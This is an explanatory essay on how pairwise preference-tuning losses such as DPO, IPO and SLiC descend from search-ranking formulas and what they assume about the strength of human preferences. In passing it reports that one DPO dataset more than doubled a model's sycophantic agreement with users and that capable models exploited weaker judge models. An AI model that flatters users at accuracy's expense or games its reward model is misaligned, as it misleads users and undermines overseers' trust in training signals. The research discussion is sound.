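# What pairwise ranking objectives assume about human values

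## How preference tuning came to share its formulas with search ranking

Preference tuning trains a language model to give responses that people, or other models standing in for people, judge to be better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after fine-tuning on example answers. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and records which is better. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss function, a quantity calculated from many such judgments. Several loss functions commonly used for preference tuning repeat formulas that search researchers published between 2002 and 2008 for ranking documents.

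An annotator who picks the first of two answers may have found it slightly better or much better, or may have picked it only because they read it first. The record is the same in each case, so its interpretation depends on the loss function.

### From documents to responses

Learning to rank is a way to train a search engine on human judgments of relevance. The training data is a collection of queries, each with a set of documents that people have graded for relevance on a scale such as 0 (useless) to 4 (perfect). A ranking function gives each document a score, and the engine sorts the documents by score. Training adjusts the function so that documents with higher grades get higher scores.

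Preference tuning has the same parts as search ranking. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt as the query and the candidate responses as the documents.

| Search ranking | Preference tuning |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Document | Response |
| Relevance grade from a judge | Choice or rating from an annotator or an AI judge |
| Relevance score | Reward |
| Ranking function | Reward model, or the language model itself |

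The last row has two entries because there are two ways to produce the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the older one, in which developers add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number per response, then train this reward model on comparisons. They then train a second model, the one that will talk to users, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The newer way, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable the response is under the model in training than under the reference policy, which is the same model before preference tuning.

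Many search engines work in two steps, with a fast retriever that fetches candidates and a slower reranker that orders them. A 2025 conference paper, *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, treats the language model as the retriever and the reward model as the reranker. Unlike the table, this version of the analogy accounts for the fact that a language model has to generate its own candidates, whereas documents exist before anyone types a query.

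A more consequential mismatch is that search researchers devised the formula to sort documents, while preference tuning also uses the sizes of the scores. A search engine's user sees the same page of results whether the top document won by a little or a lot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure built around a reward model, training raises the expected reward while a penalty keeps the language model close to the reference policy. Lambert derives the ideal solution to that trade-off, in which each response's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. The difference between two responses' scores therefore determines how much rarer the worse one becomes relative to the better one.

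### One medical question and four kinds of loss

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take. Answer A gives the correct dose, B gives the correct dose with a spelling error, and C gives a dangerous dose. Judges using the 0-to-4 scale grade them 4, 3 and 0. When annotators compare the answers in pairs, nearly all pick A over B, and nearly all pick B over C.

A pointwise loss compares each answer's score with its grade separately. Training pushes A's score towards 4, B's towards 3 and C's towards 0, so the grades function as measurements on a fixed scale.

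A pairwise loss takes two answers and a record of which one the annotator preferred. The medical question yields three such records, all in the same form: A over B, B over C, and A over C. Scores of 4, 3 and 0 for A, B and C put every pair in the right order, and so do scores of 3, 2 and 1.

A listwise loss measures how well the scores for three or more answers to one prompt reproduce the order of the whole list. Some listwise losses penalise mistakes near the top of the list more heavily than mistakes near the bottom, which suits search because few people read to the end of the results.

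Margin-based losses are pairwise losses that require the preferred answer to beat the other by a set distance, called the target margin. If the margin is one point for every pair, training aims for a gap of at least one point between the clean answer and the misspelled one, and the same minimum between the misspelled answer and the dangerous one. Other versions let the margin vary from pair to pair, so somebody has to decide how large each one should be. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) fit DPO and two rival methods, IPO and SLiC, into a single template and conclude that they differ mainly in how they treat the gap between the two answers.

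### Order, amount and what a judgment means

Ordinal data record which response is better, while cardinal data also record by how much. An annotator's choice of B over C is ordinal, and the price that the annotator would pay to receive B rather than C is cardinal. Graded labels, such as 0 to 4 or "slightly better" to "significantly better", fall between the two. The judge chooses a grade from an ordered set of categories, so even when the grades are numbers, the step from 3 to 4 may not be worth the same as the step from 0 to 1.

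Pairwise data contain choice frequency, the share of judgments in which a response wins. Strength of preference, or how much better the judge thinks the response is, has to be guessed. If 95 out of 100 annotators pick one answer and only 55 pick another in a different comparison, the first answer may have the larger advantage. This inference works when small differences are also hard to see. It fails for the medical question because a spelling error is trivial but obvious. A therefore beats B about as often as B beats C, although the first difference is cosmetic and the second could put someone in hospital.

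Annotators often supplied more information than which answer they preferred, but developers dropped it. Lambert describes the most common way of collecting preferences as a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point version has a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points, which left no option for a tie, and the training step then reduced each judgment to a choice between A and B. Ratings can lose information in the same way. The builders of UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which a language model rates the answers, turned ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The resulting record has the same form whichever lower-rated answer was chosen.

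Four questions bring out what any of these losses assumes about a judgment:

1. **Can two responses be equally good?** A reader who cares only about the dose would call A and B a tie, meaning that neither is better. If the loss has no place for ties, developers must force a winner or discard the judgment.
2. **How strong is the preference?** The loss may ignore strength, infer it from choice frequency, set one target for every pair, or take it from a label.
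3. **Did the order of presentation matter?** Position bias is the tendency to pick a response because of where it appears. If A always stood on the left, some of its victories over B may belong to the left-hand side of the screen.
4. **What is a grade worth?** A developer who trains on grades of 4, 3 and 0 has to decide whether C falls three times as far below B as B falls below A, or further, or whether only the order counts.

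Liu and colleagues surveyed the preference-tuning methods of early 2024 and found that nearly all ignored the values of the labels. Three responses labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produced the same training signal as three labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The methods also imposed an order on responses with tied labels.

### From psychology to chatbots

Learning from comparisons is much older than either field. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed placing things on a scale by asking people which of two had more of some quality, and applied the method to questions such as which of two crimes was more serious. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave the approach the form that language-model developers still use. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a hidden strength, and the probability that one item beats another depends only on how their strengths compare. When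 the weaker item wins, the model treats the result as noise around a real underlying order.

Search researchers began training ranking models on comparisons in the 2000s. Thorsten Joachims published Ranking SVM, a margin-based method, in 2002. In 2005, Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft published RankNet, a neural network that learned from pairs using a smooth loss equivalent to assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers introduced listwise losses in 2007 and 2008.

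Research on training software agents from human feedback meanwhile developed separately. In an early system called TAMER, people scored an agent's actions directly and the agent learned from a model of those scores. The research that led to chatbots used comparisons instead. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between short clips of an agent playing Atari games, trained a reward model on the choices, and trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. Researchers applied the idea to language models from 2019 on. In the best-known example, InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI trained a reward model on comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts, then used it to tune the language model on another 31,000. OpenAI said that ChatGPT used the same methods with slight changes in how the data was collected.

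In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO also starts from the Bradley–Terry model, so search ranking and preference tuning seem to share formulas more because they draw on the same statistics than because one borrowed from the other. *LiPO*, published in 2024, was the first paper to set out these relationships in full. Liu and colleagues proved that, when each prompt has two responses, DPO is the 2005 pairwise loss applied to a new kind of score, and a normalised version of SLiC applies the Ranking SVM loss in the same way.

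### Where pairwise losses stand in 2026

Comparisons were central to post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) in the InstructGPT recipe, but they now share that role with other sources of feedback. Verifiable rewards, where a program checks the response, have grown fastest. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes programming exercises in which a solution earns 1 if it gets full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. A similar checker for the medical question would compare the stated dose with a reference value. A and B would both earn 1 and C would earn 0, so the spelling error would have no effect on the training signal.

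For work that no program can check, some laboratories have turned to rubrics, lists of written criteria that a judging model applies to each response. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, states that the company stopped using reward models that output only a number for hard-to-verify tasks. It now uses rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it. The model being trained also serves as the judge, and DeepSeek says it needed only a small set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as well, but warns that developers often document these practices only in part.

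A rubric lets the person who writes it decide how strong a preference is. One template for science questions that Lambert reproduces gives each desirable feature a weight from 1 to 5 and common mistakes a weight of −1 or −2. A rubric for the painkiller question could assign 5 to the correct dose and 1 to the spelling. The difference in importance between a misspelling and a poisonous dose would then be an explicit number that people could dispute. With a pairwise loss, that difference would have to be inferred from how often people chose one answer over another.

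Many of the new judges still compare responses. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several responses to each prompt and had a generative reward model compare every possible pair, scoring each response for helpfulness and ranking the two. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds written principles, which the judge follows when a developer supplies them. NVIDIA trained this judge by rewarding it for predicting two scores and a ranking, but used only its overall scores to train the model. The company built a larger judge because capable models were getting better at exploiting the weaknesses of smaller ones. By October it had changed the method again. For the teacher model that handles chat, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes comparing every response with one fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 and averaging the scores on separate rubrics. This line of work still uses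 human preference data and side-by-side comparisons, but the judge now turns each comparison into written reasoning and numerical scores before the model learns from it.

The classic pairwise loss is easiest to find in openly documented models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's model family, including a DPO stage that uses pairs of responses chosen to differ widely in quality, on the reasoning that a model learns more from the contrast between two responses than from the quality of either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the data for that stage. In 125,000 of the pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one came from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. Another 125,000 pairs were judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 covered longer conversations.

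In the first group, the larger model's answer is always labeled "preferred", without any judgment of the individual answers. According to the same paper, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user at the expense of accuracy) in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the later stage of training with verifiable rewards. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the large-versus-small pairs alone.

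*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO to train a model that routes its work among many specialised subnetworks, with a preference set reused from the Olmo 3 project. The first attempt made the model less accurate. Once the developers switched off two mechanisms that even out the load among the subnetworks, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning. According to Lambert, DPO and its relatives perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in head-to-head studies, but developers of leading models still use them extensively because they are simple. Lambert thinks most practitioners should start with them.

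A pairwise loss can also be used with written principles. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a language model does the annotator's job, using a principle from a written list to pick the better of two answers. RLHF then proceeds as usual, with the same formula. Lambert reports that Anthropic has continued to use the method for its Claude models. It is harder to tell how large a part the method plays alongside other kinds of feedback, because the companies behind the most complex models have not published their full training recipes, and most of the detailed evidence on current practice comes from laboratories that release their models' weights.

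## The pairwise logistic loss in RankNet, reward models and DPO

Reward models and DPO both rest on the Bradley–Terry model, whose hidden strengths are positive numbers. A response's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If A has strength 9 and B has strength 1, A wins nine times out of ten. Developers usually work with the natural logarithm of the strength, which can be any number, and call it the score or reward. In terms of scores the model becomes

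P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of −2.2 gives 10%.

Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single record, this amounts to minimising

loss = −log σ(score gap),

where the score gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

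### RankNet and the reward model

In Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, the same loss appears in a slightly more general form. They used RankNet to score documents for a commercial search engine, with data from 17,004 queries and up to 1,000 documents for each. For every pair of documents the developer supplies a target T, the desired probability that the first should rank above the second. The loss is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predicted probabilities that miss their targets:

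loss = −T × gap + log(1 + exp(gap)).

If T is 1, this simplifies to log(1 + exp(−gap)), which equals −log σ(gap). Lambert lists these as the two common ways of writing the standard reward-model loss. A reward model therefore trains on RankNet's loss with every target fixed at 1.

A fixed target leaves out how much people disagree about a pair. Burges and colleagues suggested that developers could measure T by asking several people about each pair, so that a 70–30 split would give a target of 0.7. A target of one half would train the network to score two documents equally. In practice, Burges and colleagues mostly set the targets to 1 or 0 according to the documents' relevance grades, which treated "excellent" over "good" as just as certain as "excellent" over "poor".

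They also declined to assume that Bradley–Terry strengths exist, though their formula might suggest that they did. They pointed out that no set of such strengths can reproduce a ranking in which A certainly beats B and B certainly beats C.

Search developers now sometimes derive the pairwise logistic loss from DPO. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) describes a reranker for online shopping whose developers started from DPO. Their model outputs a score directly, so DPO reduces to the plain pairwise logistic loss. They also dropped the reference policy, which DPO uses partly to keep generated text from degenerating, because a reranker generates no text.

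### Deriving DPO from a penalised reward

DPO takes more work to derive, because a language model outputs text and has no score attached to it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, obtained one from the objective that RLHF already used:

maximise the average reward − β × (divergence from the reference policy).

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses the tuned model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference policy. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy.

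The first step is to find the ideal policy. Write π(y) for the probability that the tuned model gives response y, and π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference policy. Dividing the objective by β and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the problem into minimising the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the ideal policy is the exponential reweighting described earlier:

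π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(reward of y / β) / Z.

Z, the rescaling factor, is a sum over all possible responses. Nobody can compute it in practice, since their number is astronomical.

The second step solves this equation for the reward:

reward of y = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z.

The third step puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z is the same for both and cancels. This gives the pairwise logistic loss with β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the score. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any Bradley–Terry reward can be written in this form, up to a constant that may differ between prompts. The constant affects neither the predicted choices nor the ideal policy.

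Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer A to B, and that the reference policy gives the two equal probabilities. With β at 1, the ideal policy produces A nine times as often as B, which matches the annotators' split. With β at 0.1, the ratio is 9 to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion to one. A 60% majority at the same β would give about 58 to one. If choice frequency is a poor guide to how much a difference matters, a small β greatly magnifies the resulting error.

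### Why a pair loses its influence

Training follows the gradient, changing the model in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Each pair's contribution is weighted by σ(−gap), the probability that the current scores give to the choice the annotator did not make. This weight is 0.88 at a gap of −2, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.01 at 4.6. Once the scores put a pair firmly in the right order, it has little further effect, and the pairs still in the wrong order have the most influence.

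In DPO, the push raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with β as an extra factor. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the language model degenerate. But the weighting depends only on the model's current scores, so if the spelling pair and the dangerous-dose pair have the same score gap, they get the same push. Lambert complains that DPO gives every pair equal weight, by which he means that the preference record has no label for importance.

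The push also never reaches zero. However wide the gap, widening it further still lowers the loss slightly.

### One score, and only the gap

A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent circular preferences. Raheja and Pochhi note that people have such preferences, because different qualities can decide different comparisons. Suppose three answers run from long and precise to short and vague. When annotators compare neighbours, they barely notice the difference in precision and pick the shorter answer. When they compare the two extremes, the difference is obvious and they pick the longer one. If each of these preferences holds 90% of the time and each pair appears equally often, the scores that minimise the loss are all equal, so the model predicts a 50% preference for every pair.

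The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so the scores have no fixed zero point. Adding ten to the score of every answer to the painkiller question leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Two excellent answers could have the same scores as two dangerous ones, and the loss doesn't set a minimum score for an acceptable answer.

Ties raise a different problem. The Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores, but it has no outcome for "neither is better". If annotators are forced to choose between equally good answers, a thousand picks might average out to a gap of zero, but a single pick is recorded as a win for the chosen answer.

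### Turning frequencies into distances

Running the formula backwards gives the gap that each choice frequency implies, namely log(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds.

| Share choosing the preferred response | Odds | Implied score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 100% | no finite odds | infinite |

Moving from 90% to 99% agreement widens the estimated score gap slightly more than moving from 50% to 90%. Near 99%, a few annotators who misread the question can therefore change the gap more than a real shift in opinion would near 50%.

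In the painkiller example, suppose that 95% of annotators prefer A, the clean answer, to B, the misspelled one, and that 95% prefer B to C, the dangerous one. The score gap in each pair is then 2.94, which puts B halfway between A and C. By these scores, correcting a typo is worth as much as replacing a harmful dose with a safe one. Comparing A with C directly would not correct this. The two gaps add up to 5.89, so the model already predicts that A will win 99.7% of the time, and annotators would pick A nearly every time whichever flaw they thought worse.

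If the annotators were unanimous, both gaps would be infinite. DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy would then fail to keep the trained policy close to it, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite penalty. IPO addresses this problem by aiming for a fixed gap.

### When each pair has one judge

Most datasets do not contain a choice frequency for each pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vast majority either use one rater or publish only the combined verdict. When one person chooses A over B, the observed frequency is one out of one. Fitting that record alone would require an infinite gap between the two answers' scores, just as fitting a unanimous vote of a thousand people would. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a single vote with a unanimous one, because a single vote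 is a very rough estimate of the underlying probability. If the true split is 60–40, four in ten single-vote records will favour the less popular answer.

A reward model can still recover something like a frequency, because it scores responses by their features and does not store a separate gap for each pair. Suppose 1,000 different prompts each have a clean answer and a misspelled one, with one annotator per prompt, and the clean answer wins 900 times. If the network represents all the misspellings as the same flaw, the loss is lowest when that flaw reduces a response's score by 2.20 points. The 90% frequency describes a class of pairs, and the network's learned features determine which pairs belong to that class.

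A large network can also memorise individual pairs, and then the gaps keep growing. Lambert reports that developers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. The size of a learned gap therefore depends partly on when the developers stop training.

### The defence from Thurstone

A good argument for inferring strength of preference from choice frequency starts with Thurstone, who supposed that a person's impressions of the same item vary slightly from one judgment to the next, scattering around a typical value. The judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If two items are similar, their impressions overlap and the judge often reverses the choice, but reversals become rare as the items get further apart. The rate of reversals therefore measures the distance between the items, with the amount of scatter as the unit.

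Economists later built the same idea into random utility models, in which a person picks the option whose value plus a random error is highest. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with the same spread for every option, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

This is sensible for deciding which of two weights is heavier. It also seems reasonable for comparing two summaries of the same article, written in a similar style and judged by similar people. But the frequencies show only how large the difference is relative to the scatter, so the argument works only if the scatter is about the same for every pair.

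A typo and a dangerous dose break that condition. Suppose the clean answer beats the misspelled one 99% of the time. Checking a dose takes knowledge, so suppose also that a fifth of the annotators recognise that C is dangerous and the rest choose at random. B then beats C only 60% of the time. The implied gaps are 4.60 for the spelling and 0.41 for the dose, so the typo counts about eleven times as much as the overdose. Whitfill and Slocum have used a similar contrast to argue for preferences stated in money. With expert annotators, B would beat C about as often as the clean answer beats the misspelled one, but the two errors would then only count equally.

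Disagreement between people is also a problem because the loss treats a 60–40 split the same way whether the people hardly care or two opposing groups care a great deal.

### Which data fit the model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records and ask which ones a Bradley–Terry model can describe. Their condition concerns how winners and losers come to be in the same pair. Suppose that, for a given prompt, one process produces the winning response and another produces the losing one, and that neither affects the other. Some set of scores will then reproduce the choice frequencies exactly. The converse also holds, in that a process of this kind could have produced any frequencies that fit the model. Up to a constant, the score of a response is

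log(probability of appearing as the winner / probability of appearing as the loser).

No term in this expression represents quality. Pukdee and colleagues note that developers can satisfy the condition deliberately by using separate "good" and "bad" generators, which is close to what happened with the large-versus-small pairs in the Olmo 3 data. Unless later filtering linked winners to losers, the Bradley–Terry model fits such pairs perfectly, even though nobody stated a preference between any two answers. A response's score then measures how much more likely the large model was to write it than the small one.

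The condition fails badly when someone creates the winner by editing the loser, because the loser then largely determines the winner. Pukdee and colleagues treat such pairs as a warning that the model may be the wrong choice. Answers A and B are an extreme case because they differ only in one misspelled word.

When the data do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the loss then leads to the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest in KL divergence to the real choice frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. They checked this on 16 artificial items, using one set of choice frequencies that obeyed the model and one they had distorted without changing the best-fitting scores. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to their targets in both cases, so no one could have detected the distortion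 from the scores alone. The predicted choice probabilities, however, were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the distorted data, compared with 2.8 points with the data that obeyed the model.

Because of the weighting, what the model learns depends on which pairs people are shown. Pukdee and colleagues looked for this effect in real data by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and testing them all on UltraFeedback comparisons.

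| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the differences that matter in the test. SHP had the smallest gaps but high connectivity, and its accuracy was better than that of either of the first two datasets, which concentrate on safety. This pattern fits the theory, but four datasets and one test are weak evidence for a general rule. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

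For DPO, an unlucky choice of pairs can do more harm than making the result less precise. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that DPO's derivation assumes a model that can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. Real language models have far too few parameters to do this, so changing one response's probability changes others as well.

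Their example has three responses with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a model with one adjustable number. Raising the number makes the second-best response more probable and the best one less probable. If nearly all the comparisons are between the second-best response and the worst, DPO raises the number, because that is the only way to put the second-best ahead of the worst. The model then favours the second-best response over the best, and its average reward falls below its starting value. This happens even with unlimited data that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In their analysis, RLHF with a separate reward model cannot lower the average reward in this way.

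A model with one parameter is an extreme simplification, and the analysis applies to policies that stay close to the reference. But Gopalan and colleagues also built a corrected version of DPO with extra variables. When they tuned real language models, it matched held-out preferences better than DPO did, so the problem may not be limited to toy cases.

### A falling loss and an unchanged ranking

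Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a tuned model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. It was below 60% for most of the open models they tested on common preference datasets. On one set with several raters per pair, four well-known models scored between 40% and 42%. These scores are low partly because annotators tend to prefer longer answers, and a longer text has a lower probability simply because it contains more words. Correcting for length raised the figures to 53% or 54%, barely better than guessing. If training had reached the theoretical optimum, the corrected accuracy would typically have been between 73% and 98%.

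Chen and colleagues then used DPO to train three models on Anthropic's preference data and tracked the pairs that each model had ranked wrongly before training. In the run they describe in detail, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the loss fell steadily. When the model did best on held-out data, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap between responses in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

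DPO scores an answer by how much its probability has changed relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected answer 100 times as probable as the preferred one, and training reduces that to 20 times. The preferred answer now has the higher score, so DPO counts the pair as correctly ordered and gives it less weight in the gradient, even though the model is still 20 times as likely to write the rejected answer.

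Chen and colleagues also calculated how low the loss on a pair must fall before the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The threshold depends on how strongly the reference policy favours the rejected answer, and for long texts it can be very low. If both answers are 500 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments from which a model builds text), the reference policy might make each token of the rejected answer about 11% more probable. With β at 0.1, the loss would then have to fall from 0.69 to about 0.005 before the model favoured the preferred answer.

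Low ranking accuracy does not show that tuning failed. Even the theoretical optimum would misrank some pairs, because it keeps part of the reference policy's ordering. Chen and colleagues decline to use ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They also compared it with the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a rival's. The two rose together early in training. Later, as the model moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

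A low loss is also weak evidence about responses outside the pairs. Lambert describes how DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the rejected one by more, which shifts probability to other responses. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs a case with three responses, two acceptable and one far worse. A model can rank the acceptable pair correctly, achieve a lower loss than the reference policy, and still put most of its probability on the bad response. In the painkiller example, such a model would have learned to prefer correct spelling but would usually recommend the dangerous dose.

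*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) cites the sub-60% figures as a reason to treat preference tuning as a search-ranking problem. It replaces DPO's score with one based on the model's own length-adjusted probability, which removes the reference policy from the comparison.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces the weight of pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised the length-corrected win rate on a chat benchmark from 48.2% under DPO to 54.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it rose less, from 20.6% to 22.5%. Increasing the weight of incorrectly ranked pairs gave worse results than ordinary DPO.

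*FocalPO* counts a pair as wrong when DPO's score favours the rejected response, whereas Chen and colleagues used the model's probabilities. These measures can disagree, as in the 100-to-20 example, so the *FocalPO* experiment does not quite test Chen and colleagues' finding. Its result still raises a doubt about the standard gradient. Chen and colleagues noticed that the pairs a model learns easily tend to have less ambiguous labels. If many of the pairs that are hard to learn are ones on which people would disagree, the pairwise logistic loss gives the largest updates to pairs whose recorded choice is least reliable.

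## Fixed target margins in Ranking SVM, SLiC and IPO

Under the pairwise logistic loss, a wider score gap is always slightly better. Other losses set a target margin in advance. The hinge loss is zero once the preferred response leads by the target margin, while the squared loss in IPO also penalizes gaps larger than its target.

### Ranking SVM and the hinge loss

Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, trained a search engine on its users' clicks. If someone clicked the third result after passing over the second, he recorded a preference for the third. He wanted a scoring function that put as few of these pairs as possible in the wrong order. Minimising that number directly is computationally intractable, so his method, Ranking SVM, minimises a substitute:

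loss = max(0, 1 − score gap).

The loss is 0 when the preferred document scores at least 1 higher than the other, 1 when the scores are equal, and 3 when the preferred document scores 2 lower. Each wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least 1, so the total loss is at least the number of such pairs.

The target margin of 1 is meaningful only relative to the size of the ranker's weights. Joachims's scores are weighted sums of document features, so doubling every weight doubles every gap between scores, and a ranker could meet any target by increasing its weights. Ranking SVM therefore penalizes large weights, which fixes the scale on which the margin is measured.

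Now suppose annotators disagree about a pair. A share p of them prefers A to B, and the others prefer B. For a score gap g in A's favour, anywhere between −1 and 1, the average loss is

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)(1 + g) = 1 − (2p − 1)g.

If p is above one half, this falls in a straight line as g grows, so any gap below 1 is too small. Beyond 1, the majority's records add no loss, but each minority record still adds 1 + g, so the average loss rises. The best gap is therefore exactly 1 for every majority short of unanimity, whether 51% or 99%. With an even split, all gaps from −1 to 1 are equally good, and with a unanimous vote, all gaps of 1 or more are equally good.

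The hinge loss depends on which side the majority takes on each pair, but not on the size of that majority. This suited Joachims, because siding with the majority puts the fewest pairs in the wrong order. It's a stranger choice when the size of the gap matters. In the painkiller case, there is a 99% majority against the typo and a 60% majority against the overdose. The logistic loss makes the typo's gap eleven times as large as the overdose's, while the hinge loss makes the two gaps equal. That is better, but only because the hinge loss ignores both percentages.

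The count still affects how strongly training pushes the margin towards the target. The slope of the average loss is 2p − 1, where p is the majority's share, so a 99% majority pushes 49 times as hard as a 51% majority. If something pushes the other way, such as the penalty on large weights or another pair with the same features, the contested pair falls short of the target first.

### The hinge loss in SLiC

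Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied the hinge loss to language models. SLiC stands for sequence likelihood calibration, and the score is simply the log-probability that the model gives a response:

loss = max(0, 1 − log P(preferred) + log P(rejected)) − λ log P(example answer).

A lead of 1 in log-probability makes the preferred response about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The last term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary training loss on a good answer. It keeps the model near its starting point without storing a copy of the reference policy in memory.

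They used 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In the main version of the method, they trained a ranking model on these comparisons, sampled eight new summaries per post, and used the model to run a knockout tournament that produced seven winner–loser pairs. The tournament recorded only which summary won each match, so the hinge loss could not take into account how close the match was. The ranking model agreed with held-out human choices 73% of the time, but the loss used the same target margin for every pair it labeled.

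SLiC still performed well. When human raters compared four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose SLiC's summary 73% of the time and the human-written reference 13% of the time. A SLiC model with 770 million parameters also beat an RLHF model with 6 billion in 66% of comparisons, but its summaries were longer, and correcting for length removed most of the advantage. A simpler version trained directly on the human comparisons was less stable, and its summaries kept getting longer even as its loss fell as expected. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the cause was training on summaries that other models had written.

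Later implementations put DPO's score, which includes a reference policy, inside the hinge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that TRL, an open-source training library, offers this version as a one-word setting. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates how much each training pair affects a model's performance on held-out preferences. Under SLiC, the estimate is zero for a pair that has already reached its margin.

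*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) rewrites DPO as a smoothed hinge loss on the model's own log-probabilities, with a target margin equal to the gap under the reference policy. Raising β sharpens the hinge, and according to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) an infinite β gives a true hinge. The target margin differs from pair to pair and can be negative. If the reference policy makes the rejected answer 100 times as probable as the preferred one, the target is −4.6, and a model that makes the rejected answer 90 times as probable already exceeds it. SLiC's original loss would penalize the model until the preferred answer was 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one.

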